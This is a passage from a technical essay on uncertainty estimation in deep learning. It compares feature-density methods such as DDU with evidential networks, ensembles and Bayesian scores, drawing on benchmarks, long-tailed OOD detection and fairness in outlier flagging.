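Both results make sense if mutual information is read as expected regret under log loss. The learner torn between 0 and 1 predicts 0.5, which is bound to be badly wrong, while the ignorant learner's 0.5 may be close to the truth. Log loss also penalises a given error more when the true probability is near 0 or 1. So the objection is strong if "epistemic uncertainty" means ignorance of the probability, and weak if it means the loss expected from that ignorance. Posterior variance fixes only one of the two problems, because it is 0.01 for both pairs of probabilities but still three times higher for the torn learner than for the ignorant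 one.

### The same distance under the opposite name

Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty a density score measures. In *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025) use distance from the overall feature density as their aleatoric score when detecting and tracking objects in video. A fixed network turns each detected region of a frame into a feature vector, and a single Gaussian describes the vectors from a calibration set. The score is the logarithm of a new vector's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of that Gaussian, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

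They reason that blur, poor light and objects blocking the view push features away from the overall distribution, and that more computation cannot recover what the camera missed. Their epistemic score combines three other quantities: how little support the nearest calibration vectors give, how few directions those vectors spread in, and how much the features change between layers. The system switches to a larger detection model when the epistemic score is high and the aleatoric score is low, and keeps the small one when only the aleatoric score is high.

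This reverses the usual interpretation. In linear regression, the posterior variance rises with this kind of distance, so the distance measures epistemic uncertainty. Someone using DDU would take an unusual feature vector as a reason to get more labels, while Kumar and colleagues take it as a reason not to put more effort into the input.

Their evidence does not show which reading is right. On one video sequence, the aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.48 with detection error, but errors should be more common at unusual inputs under either reading. Over 21,324 detections, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.048 with each other, partly because they chose the weights in the epistemic score to reduce it. A better test would be to add many blurred examples to the training data and see whether the errors on blurred frames fall. They probably would to some extent, since a network can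 learn to recognise a blurred pedestrian, but not when the blur has removed everything that distinguishes a pedestrian from a post, and the distance is the same in both cases.

### What a single label can teach

Evidential deep learning tries to make a network directly output an estimate of its own epistemic uncertainty. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) proposes a version in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. As in PostNet, adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, but the network learns to output the evidence by minimising a loss on the training labels, without a density model.

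Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that this cannot work. The seed packets show why:

1. A learner with coarse photographs could report that the germination probability is certainly 0.5, or that it is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances. Only the second report conveys that packets differ.
2. If the training data contain one seed from each packet, half of the seeds germinate. Both reports predict this, so the labels cannot distinguish them.
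3. One type of loss scores the averaged probability. This is 0.5 under both reports, so both get a loss of 0.69 nats.
4. Another type averages the loss over the reported distribution. The certain report still gets 0.69, but the spread report gets 1.20, the average of −log 0.9 and −log 0.1. Since the logarithm is a curved function, spreading the distribution around the same average always raises this loss. The network therefore does best by reporting no epistemic uncertainty, however few labels it has seen.
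5. To prevent this, designers add a penalty for departing from the flat distribution. The penalty then determines how much spread remains.

For the loss in step 4, the effect of the penalty has an exact form. Let the penalty be λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the flat distribution, and let s_c be the share of class c among the training labels at inputs like x. The distribution that minimises the penalised loss is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

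α_c = 1 + s_c/λ

The network's evidence always adds up to 1/λ. A Bayesian learner would have α_c = 1 + n_c, where n_c is the number of labels of class c, so its evidence would grow with the data. They differ because the Bayesian learner counts its prior once, while the network's loss adds the penalty for every training example. The table gives the standard deviation of the reported probability when half of the labels are positive.

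| Labels seen | Bayesian learner | Network, λ = 0.1 | Network, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The network's figure is right only when the number of labels happens to equal 1/λ. Sensoy and colleagues penalise only the evidence for wrong classes, which removes the limit on evidence for the right class but does not tie the evidence to the number of labels. In a 2023 follow-up, Bengs and colleagues concluded that no loss on single labels seems to reward faithful epistemic uncertainty the way log loss rewards accurate probabilities.

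Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, extended the analysis to a wide class of evidential methods and found that the learned epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data. They think these methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, related to energy-based models, which score inputs with an unnormalised density. If so, the evidence in an evidential network works much like feature density, and the network's success in detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor test of how well it describes the class probabilities. According to Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, this line of criticism shows that evidential estimates are meaningful only in a relative sense, because the regulariser controls their size.

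### Errors that all the models share

Ensembles and Bayesian networks do not learn their epistemic uncertainty from a loss of this kind, but Jiménez and colleagues argue that their estimates are still incomplete. These methods measure how much plausible models differ, so they miss any error the models share. This error, called bias, can arise because no model in the family fits the truth. It can also arise in very flexible networks, because regularisation and limited data pull all of them towards simpler functions.

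Their example is a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and flattens out on the right, where there is a lot. They trained a deep ensemble in which each network predicts a mean and a noise variance. On the left, the networks smoothed over the oscillations, and the ensemble gave low epistemic and high aleatoric uncertainty, the opposite of the truth.

This happens because a network estimates the noise from its own errors. If its prediction misses the true average by b, the expected squared error is σ² + b², and the network's noise estimate includes both terms. At x = 0.2 on their curve, σ² is 0.0016. If every network missed the curve by 0.5 in the same direction at that point, each would learn a noise variance of about 0.25, over 150 times too high. The variance between their predictions would be zero, although the regret under squared loss would be 0.25.

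Jiménez and colleagues add that the methods do not even capture all the differences between models. Networks that differ only in their random seeds show how much the result depends on the training procedure, but not on which examples were in the training set. Other methods include different sources of variation, so their estimates are hard to compare. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a complete account of epistemic uncertainty is unattainable, because nobody has access to the true probabilities.

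### Two labels for the same input

The argument from single labels depends on each input having only one label. Suppose the learner sees two seeds from every packet. If every packet has a germination probability of 0.5, the two seeds will have the same outcome half of the time. If half of the packets have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the outcomes will match 82% of the time. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen described this dependence, which arises because the two seeds share an unknown kind.

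Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turned this into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Their model learns to predict pairs of independent responses to the same input, and it may look at one response before predicting the other, which they call cheating. A model that already knows the true probability gains nothing from looking. In the seed example, a learner that cannot tell the kinds apart predicts 0.5 for a single seed, and raises this to 0.82 after seeing another seed from the packet germinate. The difference gives the variance of the unknown probability:

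0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16

The sharper camera would remove exactly this part of the variance. Johnson and colleagues prove that cheating whenever it helps is equivalent to being second-order calibrated. Second-order calibration means that, among all inputs the model responds to in the same way, the variance it reports equals the variance of the true probabilities.

Repeated labels can also be used to detect shared errors. In the example of the oscillating curve, half the average squared difference between two labels at the same input is the noise variance, 0.0016. The prediction's average squared error is 0.25, so nearly all of it must come from the model rather than from noise. This answers the claim that bias cannot be measured, but only where someone has collected repeated labels.

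The guarantee holds only on average over a group of inputs from the same source as the training data. If a packet of a third kind arrives, the reported variance may be wrong. Some labels also cannot be repeated. A patient either recovers or does not, and a second patient with the same record may have a different hidden condition.

### What these objections mean for feature density

The objection to learning from single labels does not apply to DDU, because it does not train its Gaussians to minimise a loss on a second-order distribution, and the classifier that supplies the features learns from an ordinary loss, which does reward accurate probabilities. The objection partly applies to PostNet and NatPN, which take their evidence from a density but train that density with a second-order loss and a regulariser.

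DDU avoids the problem because its density does not estimate anything about the label probabilities, which is also its weakness. If someone collected fifty outcomes for every seed packet instead of one, a learner could work out exactly what it did not know about the germination rates, but DDU's density score would not change if the features stayed the same.

The objection about shared errors applies fully to DDU. A network can fit a region badly even where training examples are plentiful and the density is therefore high. DDU would report low epistemic uncertainty there, while its other score, the softmax entropy, could be high because the network never learned to separate the classes. DDU would then count the error as aleatoric, as in the ensemble example. The dependence on the modeller also remains, since the density is computed with the current feature map taken as given.

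The division can still be useful despite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's point, provided that the user states what information and which models are available. Regret at an input meets this requirement better than density does, because it compares a particular prediction with a stated reference. Whether density ranks inputs in the same order as regret is partly an empirical question.

### Fourteen methods ranked by regret

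The July 2026 benchmark in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* tests this with repeated labels. Its main dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Paplhám and colleagues treated the share of votes for each class as its true probability. They compared fourteen methods, using networks of the same type trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with one label each, and ran everything with three random seeds.

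For each method, they imagined answering the test images in order of increasing epistemic score and tracked the average regret on the images answered so far. Averaging this over all stages gives the regret area, which they rescaled so that 0 means ordering by true regret and 1 means ordering at random. For OOD detection, the near set was CIFAR-100 and the far sets were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table shows five of the methods, with regret measured under log loss.

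| Method | Regret area, rescaled | Regret area, nats | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.153 | 0.814 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 90.3% |
| DDU | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 95.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.136 | 0.902 | 0.929 | 95.9% |
| PostNet | 0.576 | 0.319 | 0.837 | 0.888 | 93.5% |
| NatPN | 1.858 | 0.514 | 0.256 | 0.219 | 94.7% |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the fourteen methods' ranking by regret and their ranking by OOD detection was 0.18 for the near set and 0.04 for the far sets. Randomness in the rankings does not explain these low values, since the regret rankings from two seeds had a correlation of 0.93 and the rankings for near and far OOD detection had a correlation of 0.92.

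With only fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so these figures do not rule out a moderate relationship. The correlation also varies between datasets. On APPA-REAL, where the task is to guess how old a face looks, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. DCIC is a group of eight smaller image datasets of subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscope images. On the five whose regret rankings were stable across seeds, the median correlation was 0.21. Together, the results are fairly strong evidence that a method's success at OOD detection is a poor guide to how well it finds the inputs where it predicts badly.

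DDU, which uses feature density, was best at far OOD detection on CIFAR-10H, second best at near OOD detection and fifth on regret. On DCIC it had the highest average AUROC of fifteen methods, 0.921, but came fourteenth on regret, with an average rescaled area of 0.949. On four of the eight datasets its area was above 1, meaning that answering the images in random order would have been better. These networks had trained on the full distribution of human labels for each image. With one label per image, DDU again had the highest AUROC but came ninth on regret.

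Small training sets probably explain part of this. On APPA-REAL, DDU had the worst regret, 1.132. It had to fit a density for each of 101 ages using 2,048 features and 4,113 images, about 40 per age. It also rated photographs of places and objects as more familiar than faces, with a far AUROC of 0.223. A simple classifier trained on examples of both could separate them almost perfectly using the same features, so the features contained information that the density did not capture.

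DDU's ranking also depends on the loss. Under zero-one loss, DDU had the best rescaled regret area of all fourteen epistemic scores on CIFAR-10H, at 0.089, compared with 0.347 for the deep ensemble's epistemic score. But the ensemble's total uncertainty did better, at 0.066. The ensemble's epistemic score probably does badly here because it is zero whenever all members choose the same class, which leaves most images tied.

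### Why evidential networks came first

Evidential networks' first place on CIFAR-10H is surprising, given the criticism of how they learn their uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues do not explain it, but their figures suggest a reason. The rescaled area measures only how well a method orders its own regret, and evidential networks had a lot of regret. They ranked twelfth in accuracy, and their unscaled area was 0.814 nats, the largest of all fourteen methods and six times that of the deep ensemble.

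A regret of 0.814 nats is what a network gets if it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.44 when the label is certain. Since the ordering was close to ideal, most of this regret cannot come from a few bad mistakes. The network must have been underconfident on most images. Suppose that an image clearly belongs to one of K classes and that the network has evidence e for that class and none for the others. It then gives the correct class a probability of (1 + e)/(K + e), so its regret is

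log( (K + e) / (1 + e) )

With ten classes, this regret is 0.60 nats for e = 10 and 0.09 nats for e = 100. The network's epistemic score, K/(K + e), also falls as e rises. The score ranks clear, correctly classified images by regret almost automatically, because their regret comes from the same lack of evidence that the score measures. That does not make the score a good measure of how much the network could still learn about these images.

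The evidential networks came first without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. On CIFAR-10H, their epistemic and aleatoric scores had a rank correlation of 0.999, and ordering the images by either score gave almost the same regret area (0.152 for aleatoric and 0.153 for epistemic).

They also do not lead everywhere. Under the Brier loss, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, they came thirteenth on CIFAR-10H with 0.264, though this varied a lot between seeds. On DCIC, they had the lowest log-loss regret area on seven of the eight datasets with one label per image, but on none with the full distribution of human labels, where they came sixth on average. On APPA-REAL, they came tenth of fourteen.

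The regulariser cannot be the only reason for their success, because Paplhám and colleagues left it out on DCIC and APPA-REAL after finding that, on APPA-REAL, any positive weight made the network assign every age the same probability. This is an extreme case of the problem Bengs and colleagues identified, in which the regulariser rather than the data determines the result.

### Whether correlated estimates are a failure

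Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared nineteen methods and found that their aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on standard benchmarks. They concluded that the two estimates capture the same notion of uncertainty.

Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities are correlated too. On CIFAR-10H under log loss, the noise in the human labels and the regret of the networks had a rank correlation of 0.87. This is plausible, because networks tend to predict worst on images that people find ambiguous. An accurate method should then give correlated estimates, so a high correlation alone does not show that a method has failed. On this view, a correlation of 0.999 is still suspicious, but those of most other methods, such as 0.77 for the deep ensemble and 0.64 for DDU, are not obviously too high.

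The way the benchmark estimates the true probabilities may somewhat inflate the 0.87 correlation. If 49 people call an image a cat and one person clicks on "dog" by mistake, the measured noise is 0.10 nats instead of 0. A network that gives "dog" a probability of 0.00001 also has a regret of 0.13 nats instead of almost 0. Stray votes therefore raise both the measured noise and the regret. The correlation also depends on the training labels. On Pig, one of the DCIC datasets, it was 0.12 for networks trained on one label per image and −0.16 for those trained on the full distribution of human labels.

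Pig and Treeversity#6, a dataset of tree photographs, are more informative because true total loss and regret order their images quite differently. Paplhám and colleagues measured how close a method can come to the best possible trade-offs between total loss and regret, on a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is a random order. They let each method combine its two estimates with any weights, including negative ones, and chose the weights on the test images, which gives the combination an advantage. For the median method, the best combination was only 4% closer to the optimum than the best single estimate on Pig, and 9% closer on Treeversity#6. The remaining gaps were 0.40 and 0.28.

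So the reply weakens the inference that Mucsányi and colleagues drew from the correlations, but their practical conclusion mostly holds. DDU gained more than most methods from having two scores, which supports the original reason for computing density and entropy separately. Combining them reduced its gap by 17% on CIFAR-10H and by 16% on Treeversity#6. Even so, its remaining gap on Treeversity#6 was 0.28, the same as the median method's.

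## Rare but well-learned inputs that score as unknown

A network can learn a rare kind of input just as well as a common one. The rare kind still tends to have a lower feature density, because density reflects what share of the training data lies nearby. A cut-off on density can therefore mark inputs as unknown even though the network predicts them correctly.

### What a small class loses

DDU's density weights each class's Gaussian by q(y), the class's share of the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), which extends the method to labelling every pixel of an image, also takes these shares directly from the training set. At the centre μ_y of a class that lies far from the others, only that class's term matters, so

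log q(μ_y) = log q(y) − ½ log det Σ_y − (H/2) log 2π

where Σ_y is the covariance matrix of the class and H is the number of features. Suppose a wildlife camera has taken a hundred photographs of deer for every photograph of a badger, and the features of the two classes are equally spread out. The log density at the badger centre is then lower by ln 100, or about 4.6. The formula has no term for accuracy, so the penalty is the same whether the network labels 99% of the badgers correctly or 60%. Collecting ten times as many photographs doesn't change it either, although the posterior variance for badgers would fall.

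The effect of a 4.6 difference in log density depends on how much the log density varies among ordinary inputs. Within one Gaussian class with H features, its standard deviation is √(H/2), which is 2.2 for ten features and 16 for 512. A cut-off that flags 1% of the deer would flag about 17% of the badgers with ten features, but only about 2% with 512. Class share is therefore a minor problem by itself in a large feature space, where a 10% difference in the spread of the features changes the log density by far more.

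### Few examples and hidden subgroups

Small classes lose much more through their covariance matrices. A matrix fitted to few examples is too narrow in some directions, so a new member of the class appears far from the centre. If the features are Gaussian, standard formulas give the average loss in log density for a new member, relative to a Gaussian with the true mean and covariance. The table shows this loss for 512 features.

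| Training examples in the class | Average loss in log density |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 190 |
| 600 | 1,360 |

Going from 5,000 examples to 1,000 lowers the log-density by about 170, while the smaller class share lowers it by only ln 5, or 1.6. With 512 examples or fewer, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the density is undefined unless the designer adjusts the matrix. The drop in log-density does come from a lack of knowledge, but about the shape of the class in feature space. The classifier may need to know much less than that to choose the right label.

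Rare inputs can also be hidden inside a large class. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), Feldman describes each class as a mixture of subpopulations, some of them rare. Suppose a subgroup makes up a share s of its class, and its centre is δ standard deviations from the centre of the rest. A single Gaussian fitted to the whole class gives the centre of the subgroup a squared Mahalanobis distance of

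M² = (1 − s)²δ² / (1 + s(1 − s)δ²)

For s = 0.02 and δ = 10 this is 32, which lowers the log density by 16. A cut-off that flags 1% of the rest of the class would flag nearly all of the subgroup with ten features and about 8% of it with 512. This can happen even if the subgroup has a thousand training examples, all correctly classified. The penalty disappears if training moves the subgroup into the middle of the class.

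### How 2% of inputs can cause a third of the alarms

Suppose a subgroup makes up 2% of inputs, the cut-off flags 80% of it, and the overall alarm rate is 5%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 200 belong to the subgroup and 160 of these set off an alarm, which is 32% of the 500 total alarms. The other 340 alarms come from 9,800 inputs, a rate of about 3.5%, so members of the subgroup are about 23 times as likely to set off an alarm as other inputs. If the network is right about 99% of the subgroup, nearly all of its 160 alarms lead to needless questions to a mentor.

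AUROC, the usual benchmark metric, would hardly reflect the problem because it is an average over the in-distribution inputs. A group that makes up 2% of those inputs can lower it by at most about 0.02. If a score has an AUROC of 0.979 on the other 98% and only 0.5 on the subgroup, its overall AUROC is still 0.969.

### Mastered, poorly learned or noisy

Three groups of inputs can be equally rare and have the same feature density but need different treatment. In the table, each group has two possible labels, and losses are log losses in nats.

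| Rare group | True probability | Model's probability | Noise | Regret | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.003 | Answer |
| Poorly learned | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 | Ask, or collect labels |
| Noisy | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.002 | Accept the noise, or find better inputs |

In DDU, softmax entropy is high for both the poorly learned group and the noisy one, and feature density doesn't separate them either. In the Dirty-MNIST experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues found that ambiguous and clear digits had overlapping feature densities.

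D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tried to separate atypical training examples from noisy ones by how quickly a network learns them. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images were atypical, 20% had randomly shuffled labels and 60% were typical. In one version, the atypical images were ordinary images that appeared once, while the typical ones appeared twice. In the other, they were images that an existing consistency score rated least like the rest of the data. At each stage of training, D'souza and colleagues ranked the images by the probability the network gave to each image's label.

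Without data augmentation, which creates altered copies of images by flipping or cropping them, the atypical and noisy images largely overlapped in rank, and the overlap grew during training. With augmentation, the atypical images rose in the ranking while the noisy ones mostly stayed at the bottom. The separation was best when the researchers augmented only the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities at each pass through the data. Augmentation helps a network learn a rare pattern but can't help it predict a random label. But the method needs each image's label, so it can sort a training set but not the new inputs an agent meets.

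*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) proposes a test that works on unlabelled inputs. The test approximates a trained network by a linear model whose features are the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters, and computes the variance of the linear model's prediction in two ways. The equal-noise variance assumes the same label noise everywhere, as in ordinary linear regression. The leave-one-out variance measures how much the prediction would change without each training example, so it is larger where nearby examples have large errors. The ratio of leave-one-out to equal-noise variance should therefore be high where labels are noisy.

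They tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They randomly grouped the original classes into two, shuffled the labels of one original class and removed another from the training data. The ratio identified test images from the noisy class with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST and 0.99 on Fashion-MNIST. For the missing class, its AUROC was only 0.69 and 0.58, compared with 0.80 and 0.69 for the equal-noise variance. The results varied a lot between the five runs, especially on Fashion-MNIST.

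This is good evidence that noise can be told apart from missing data, but the experiment had no group that was both rare and well learned. Such a group would probably have a high equal-noise variance because it has few training examples, and a low ratio because those examples are well fitted. A poorly learned group without noisy labels could have similar values.

### Small groups and regret

One argument for density is that small groups often have higher regret, which is true if the network learns each group separately. The expected regret under squared loss is then the noise variance divided by the number of examples in the group, so a group with a hundredth as many examples has a hundred times the regret.

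The argument weakens when groups share structure. Suppose a learner estimates the average label in a common group with 10,000 examples and a rare group with 100, where the labels have a noise variance of 1. The learner also has a correct prior on the difference between the two averages, with mean zero and a given standard deviation.

| Expected difference between groups | Regret, common group | Regret, rare group | Ratio |
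|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (learned separately) | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

If the two groups' features have the same spread, their log densities differ by 4.6 in every row. When the groups are nearly alike, the learner learns about the rare group from the common group's examples, but density does not reflect this. Even a regret of 0.01 may be low enough for the learner to answer, since it is only a hundredth of the noise variance.

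The evidence from real networks supports the defence on average. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, defined the atypicality of an input as

a(x) = −max_y log p(x | y)

and estimated it from Gaussians fitted to a network's features. The formula leaves out class shares, which they treat separately as the atypicality of a class. In image and text classification, accuracy fell steadily as atypicality rose, and the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew. Among inputs with the same confidence, the network was more overconfident about the atypical ones. For logistic regression on Gaussian inputs, they proved that average overconfidence rises with atypicality under certain conditions, and that the difference is larger with fewer training examples.

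These results are average accuracies for large groups of inputs sorted by atypicality. The averages would fall in the same way if the network handled most of the atypical inputs well and a minority very badly. A density score can therefore be useful overall and still be wrong about an entire subgroup.

### Training sets with a long tail

Researchers have tested for confusion between rare and unfamiliar inputs on long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have most of the examples. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the balanced CIFAR-10 and on a version whose most common class had a hundred times as many images as its rarest. They compared six detection methods on six sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The table shows three of the methods, with AUROC and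 accuracy in per cent.

| Method | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, long-tailed | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 85.9 | 72.3 | 93.5 | 72.3 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.7 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 73.3 |
| NTOM | 96.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 66.4 |

Outlier Exposure trains the network to give uniform probabilities on a separate collection of OOD images, and NTOM trains it to put such images in an extra class. All six methods did worse on the long-tailed data, by 4 to 14 points of AUROC. In a feature plot for a network trained with Outlier Exposure, the rare classes "horse" and "ship" overlapped heavily with the OOD images, while common classes such as "airplane" were well separated.

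The experiment does not isolate rare inputs that the networks had learned well. Accuracy fell by 18 to 35 points, presumably mostly on the rare classes, so high uncertainty was justified for many of those images. The six methods also score the classifier's output rather than feature density, but the overlap in the plot would be a problem for density too.

Wang and colleagues also combined Outlier Exposure with three standard methods for long-tailed classification, but none of them raised Outlier Exposure's AUROC. Their own method adds a training loss that pulls together the images of each rare class and pushes them away from OOD images. This raised AUROC from 89.9 to 91.0 and accuracy from 73.3% to 77.1%. These gains are modest, and the method requires a collection of OOD images for training.

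*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) distinguishes between mistaking rare-class inputs for out-of-distribution (OOD) ones and assigning OOD inputs to common classes. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines OOD inputs as those whose labels are outside the known set, so an input with a known label is in-distribution however rare its class is.

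According to Wang and colleagues, a medical-imaging study by Roy and colleagues (2022) treats all the rare classes as OOD and tests whether the detector finds them. An alarm on a rare class therefore counts as a success in that study but as an error in the CIFAR-10 test. The study's definition makes sense if doctors want a specialist to see every rare condition, including those the network has mastered. But the alarm then shows only that a condition is rare, not whether the network knows it.

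### Unequal flagging

Outlier detectors, which flag unusual records in applications such as fraud detection, raise the same problem for groups of people. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, simulated two groups and gradually made one larger than the other. The smaller group received higher outlier scores, and the detector flagged its members more often as the size gap grew. Shekhar and colleagues point out that if investigators can check only a limited number of people, flagging too many members of the small group means checking too few of the large one.

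Whether a smaller group is flagged more often can depend on the detector. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same share of true outliers, 5% or 10%, and randomly removed up to 80% of one group. Isolation Forest, which counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a point from the others, flagged the smaller group too often. So did an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each record and flags those it reconstructs badly. Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, flagged the smaller group less often than the other.

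These simulations show the direction of the effects, but not how large they would be in real populations. A single cut-off on feature density, like Isolation Forest, compares all inputs on one global scale, so it should also flag sparse groups too often. Ding and colleagues also proved that Isolation Forest separates points more easily in the more spread-out of two equally large groups, so this bias doesn't require a difference in group size. Local comparison doesn't fully solve the problem, because Local Outlier Factor wrongly flagged more and more clusters when they split one group into many small ones.

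There is less direct evidence on skin types. Yuksekgonul and colleagues studied a classifier of skin conditions on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of clinical photographs labelled by skin tone. They used atypicality to adjust the classifier's probabilities, which improved accuracy and calibration across the skin-tone groups without using the labels. The group with the lowest accuracy reached 0.69, compared with 0.63 for the best group under two other recalibration methods. They did not report how often a cut-off on atypicality would flag each skin tone, so the study doesn't show whether density leads to unequal flagging. But it does show that a model can use atypicality to improve its predictions on unusual inputs instead of declining to make them.

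### Mutual information and unlikely classes

Bayesian scores can have the opposite problem. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that the variance of a class's probability p_k across plausible models can't exceed μ_k(1 − μ_k), where μ_k is its average. The variance of an unlikely class is therefore always small. They propose dividing by the average:

C_k = Var(p_k) / (2μ_k)

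The sum of C_k over the classes approximately equals the mutual information. Mutual information is an exact sum of one term per class, but Toure and Stephens note that each term also shrinks to zero as its class becomes unlikely.

Suppose two equally plausible models disagree about the odds of a class by a factor of about nine. If they give it probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the mutual information between the label and the choice of model is 0.131 nats. If they give it 0.002 and 0.018, the mutual information is only 0.0037 nats, about 35 times smaller, and the variance of the predicted probability is nearly a thousand times smaller. These smaller scores are right for estimating expected regret under log loss, because a class that almost never occurs contributes little to the average loss. But they are misleading if missing the unlikely class, such as a serious disease, would be much worse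 than the other errors.

The result concerns classes that are improbable for a given input, not classes that are rare in the training data. If the plausible models give a rare disease probabilities between 0.4 and 0.9 on a particular scan, mutual information still reflects their disagreement. But if they all give it a probability near zero, mutual information will be low even if the patient has the disease. Density can be low for a rare disease that the network recognises easily, so density and mutual information tend to produce different errors.

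Toure and Stephens tested this on 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded for eye disease caused by diabetes. A Bayesian network passed some photographs on to a doctor and graded the rest. When it passed on 20% of them, it wrongly graded as safe 34% of the remaining patients who needed treatment if it chose the photographs by mutual information, 41% if it used the summed variance of the two serious grades, and 30% if it used the larger C_k of those grades. With another method of approximating the posterior, C_k had almost no advantage over mutual information, and a score based on how the models trade probability between safe and serious grades did much better than either.

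*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that as a network sees more in-distribution data, its epistemic uncertainty falls and becomes less useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. This fall helps when the inputs come from a rare group that the network has learned well, because the group no longer looks unknown.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest repair is to remove the class shares. DDU could use the highest class density, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues do, or give every class equal weight. Either change restores the 4.6 that the badgers lost. But class shares help indicate whether an input is OOD. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD and are spread evenly over the regions of ten classes, so that each region receives 0.1% of all inputs as OOD inputs. If deer make up 10% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs in their region are OOD. If badgers make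 up 0.1%, half of the inputs in their region are OOD. Without the class shares, the score doesn't reflect this difference.

A class-balanced density can also correct for unequal covariance estimates by using one covariance matrix for all classes. Copying the badger photographs until there are as many as deer does not help, because the copies contain no new information about the shape of the class. With 50,000 training examples in total and 512 features, sharing the matrix reduces the average loss for a new member of a class with 1,000 examples from 190 to less than 2. But this assumes that every class has the same shape, and a rare class with more varied members would still have a low density. Neither class balancing nor a shared matrix helps a subgroup hidden in a large class unless someone has identified it.

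Per-group thresholds set a separate cut-off for each group, for example at the density that 5% of its own members fall below. The subgroup in the alarm example would then supply 2% of the alarms instead of 32%. This has several costs:

- Equal flag rates ignore real differences in regret. If the network is wrong about 40% of a group, a 5% flag rate can catch at most an eighth of those errors.
- The cut-off for a small group is imprecise. With 100 validation examples, it depends on about five of them, and the true flag rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around 5%.
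- The system must know which group an input belongs to. Shekhar and colleagues note that using attributes such as race at decision time is unlawful in many settings. Using the predicted class avoids this, but an OOD input that the network labels "badger" then gets the more lenient badger cut-off.

FairOD uses group membership in training but not at decision time. Training pushes the groups' flag rates together while trying to preserve the ranking that an ordinary detector gives within each group, which assumes that this ranking is accurate. Shekhar and colleagues also prove that if a detector is better than random and flags all groups equally often, true outliers must be over-represented among the flagged members of at least one group. A classifier later trained only on the flagged cases will learn a wrong base rate for that group.

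Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust the predicted probabilities instead of declining the input, so the network still answers on rare inputs. Their correction depends on atypicality and class, so it needs a labelled calibration set that includes unusual inputs. It also treats two equally atypical inputs with the same predicted probabilities identically, even if the network has learned one kind well and not the other. Testing the network on labelled examples of each kind can distinguish these cases. If it gets 99 out of 100 labelled badger photographs right, its error rate on badgers is very likely below 5%, whatever their density. But this only works for groups that someone has thought to test.

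## New inputs that score as familiar

Feature density can also make the opposite error and rate an input as familiar when the network was trained on nothing like it. A false alarm on a rare but well-learned input leads to a needless question, while a new input with high density gets an answer that nobody checks. One cause of this second error is feature collapse, which results from how classifiers learn.

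### What training gives up

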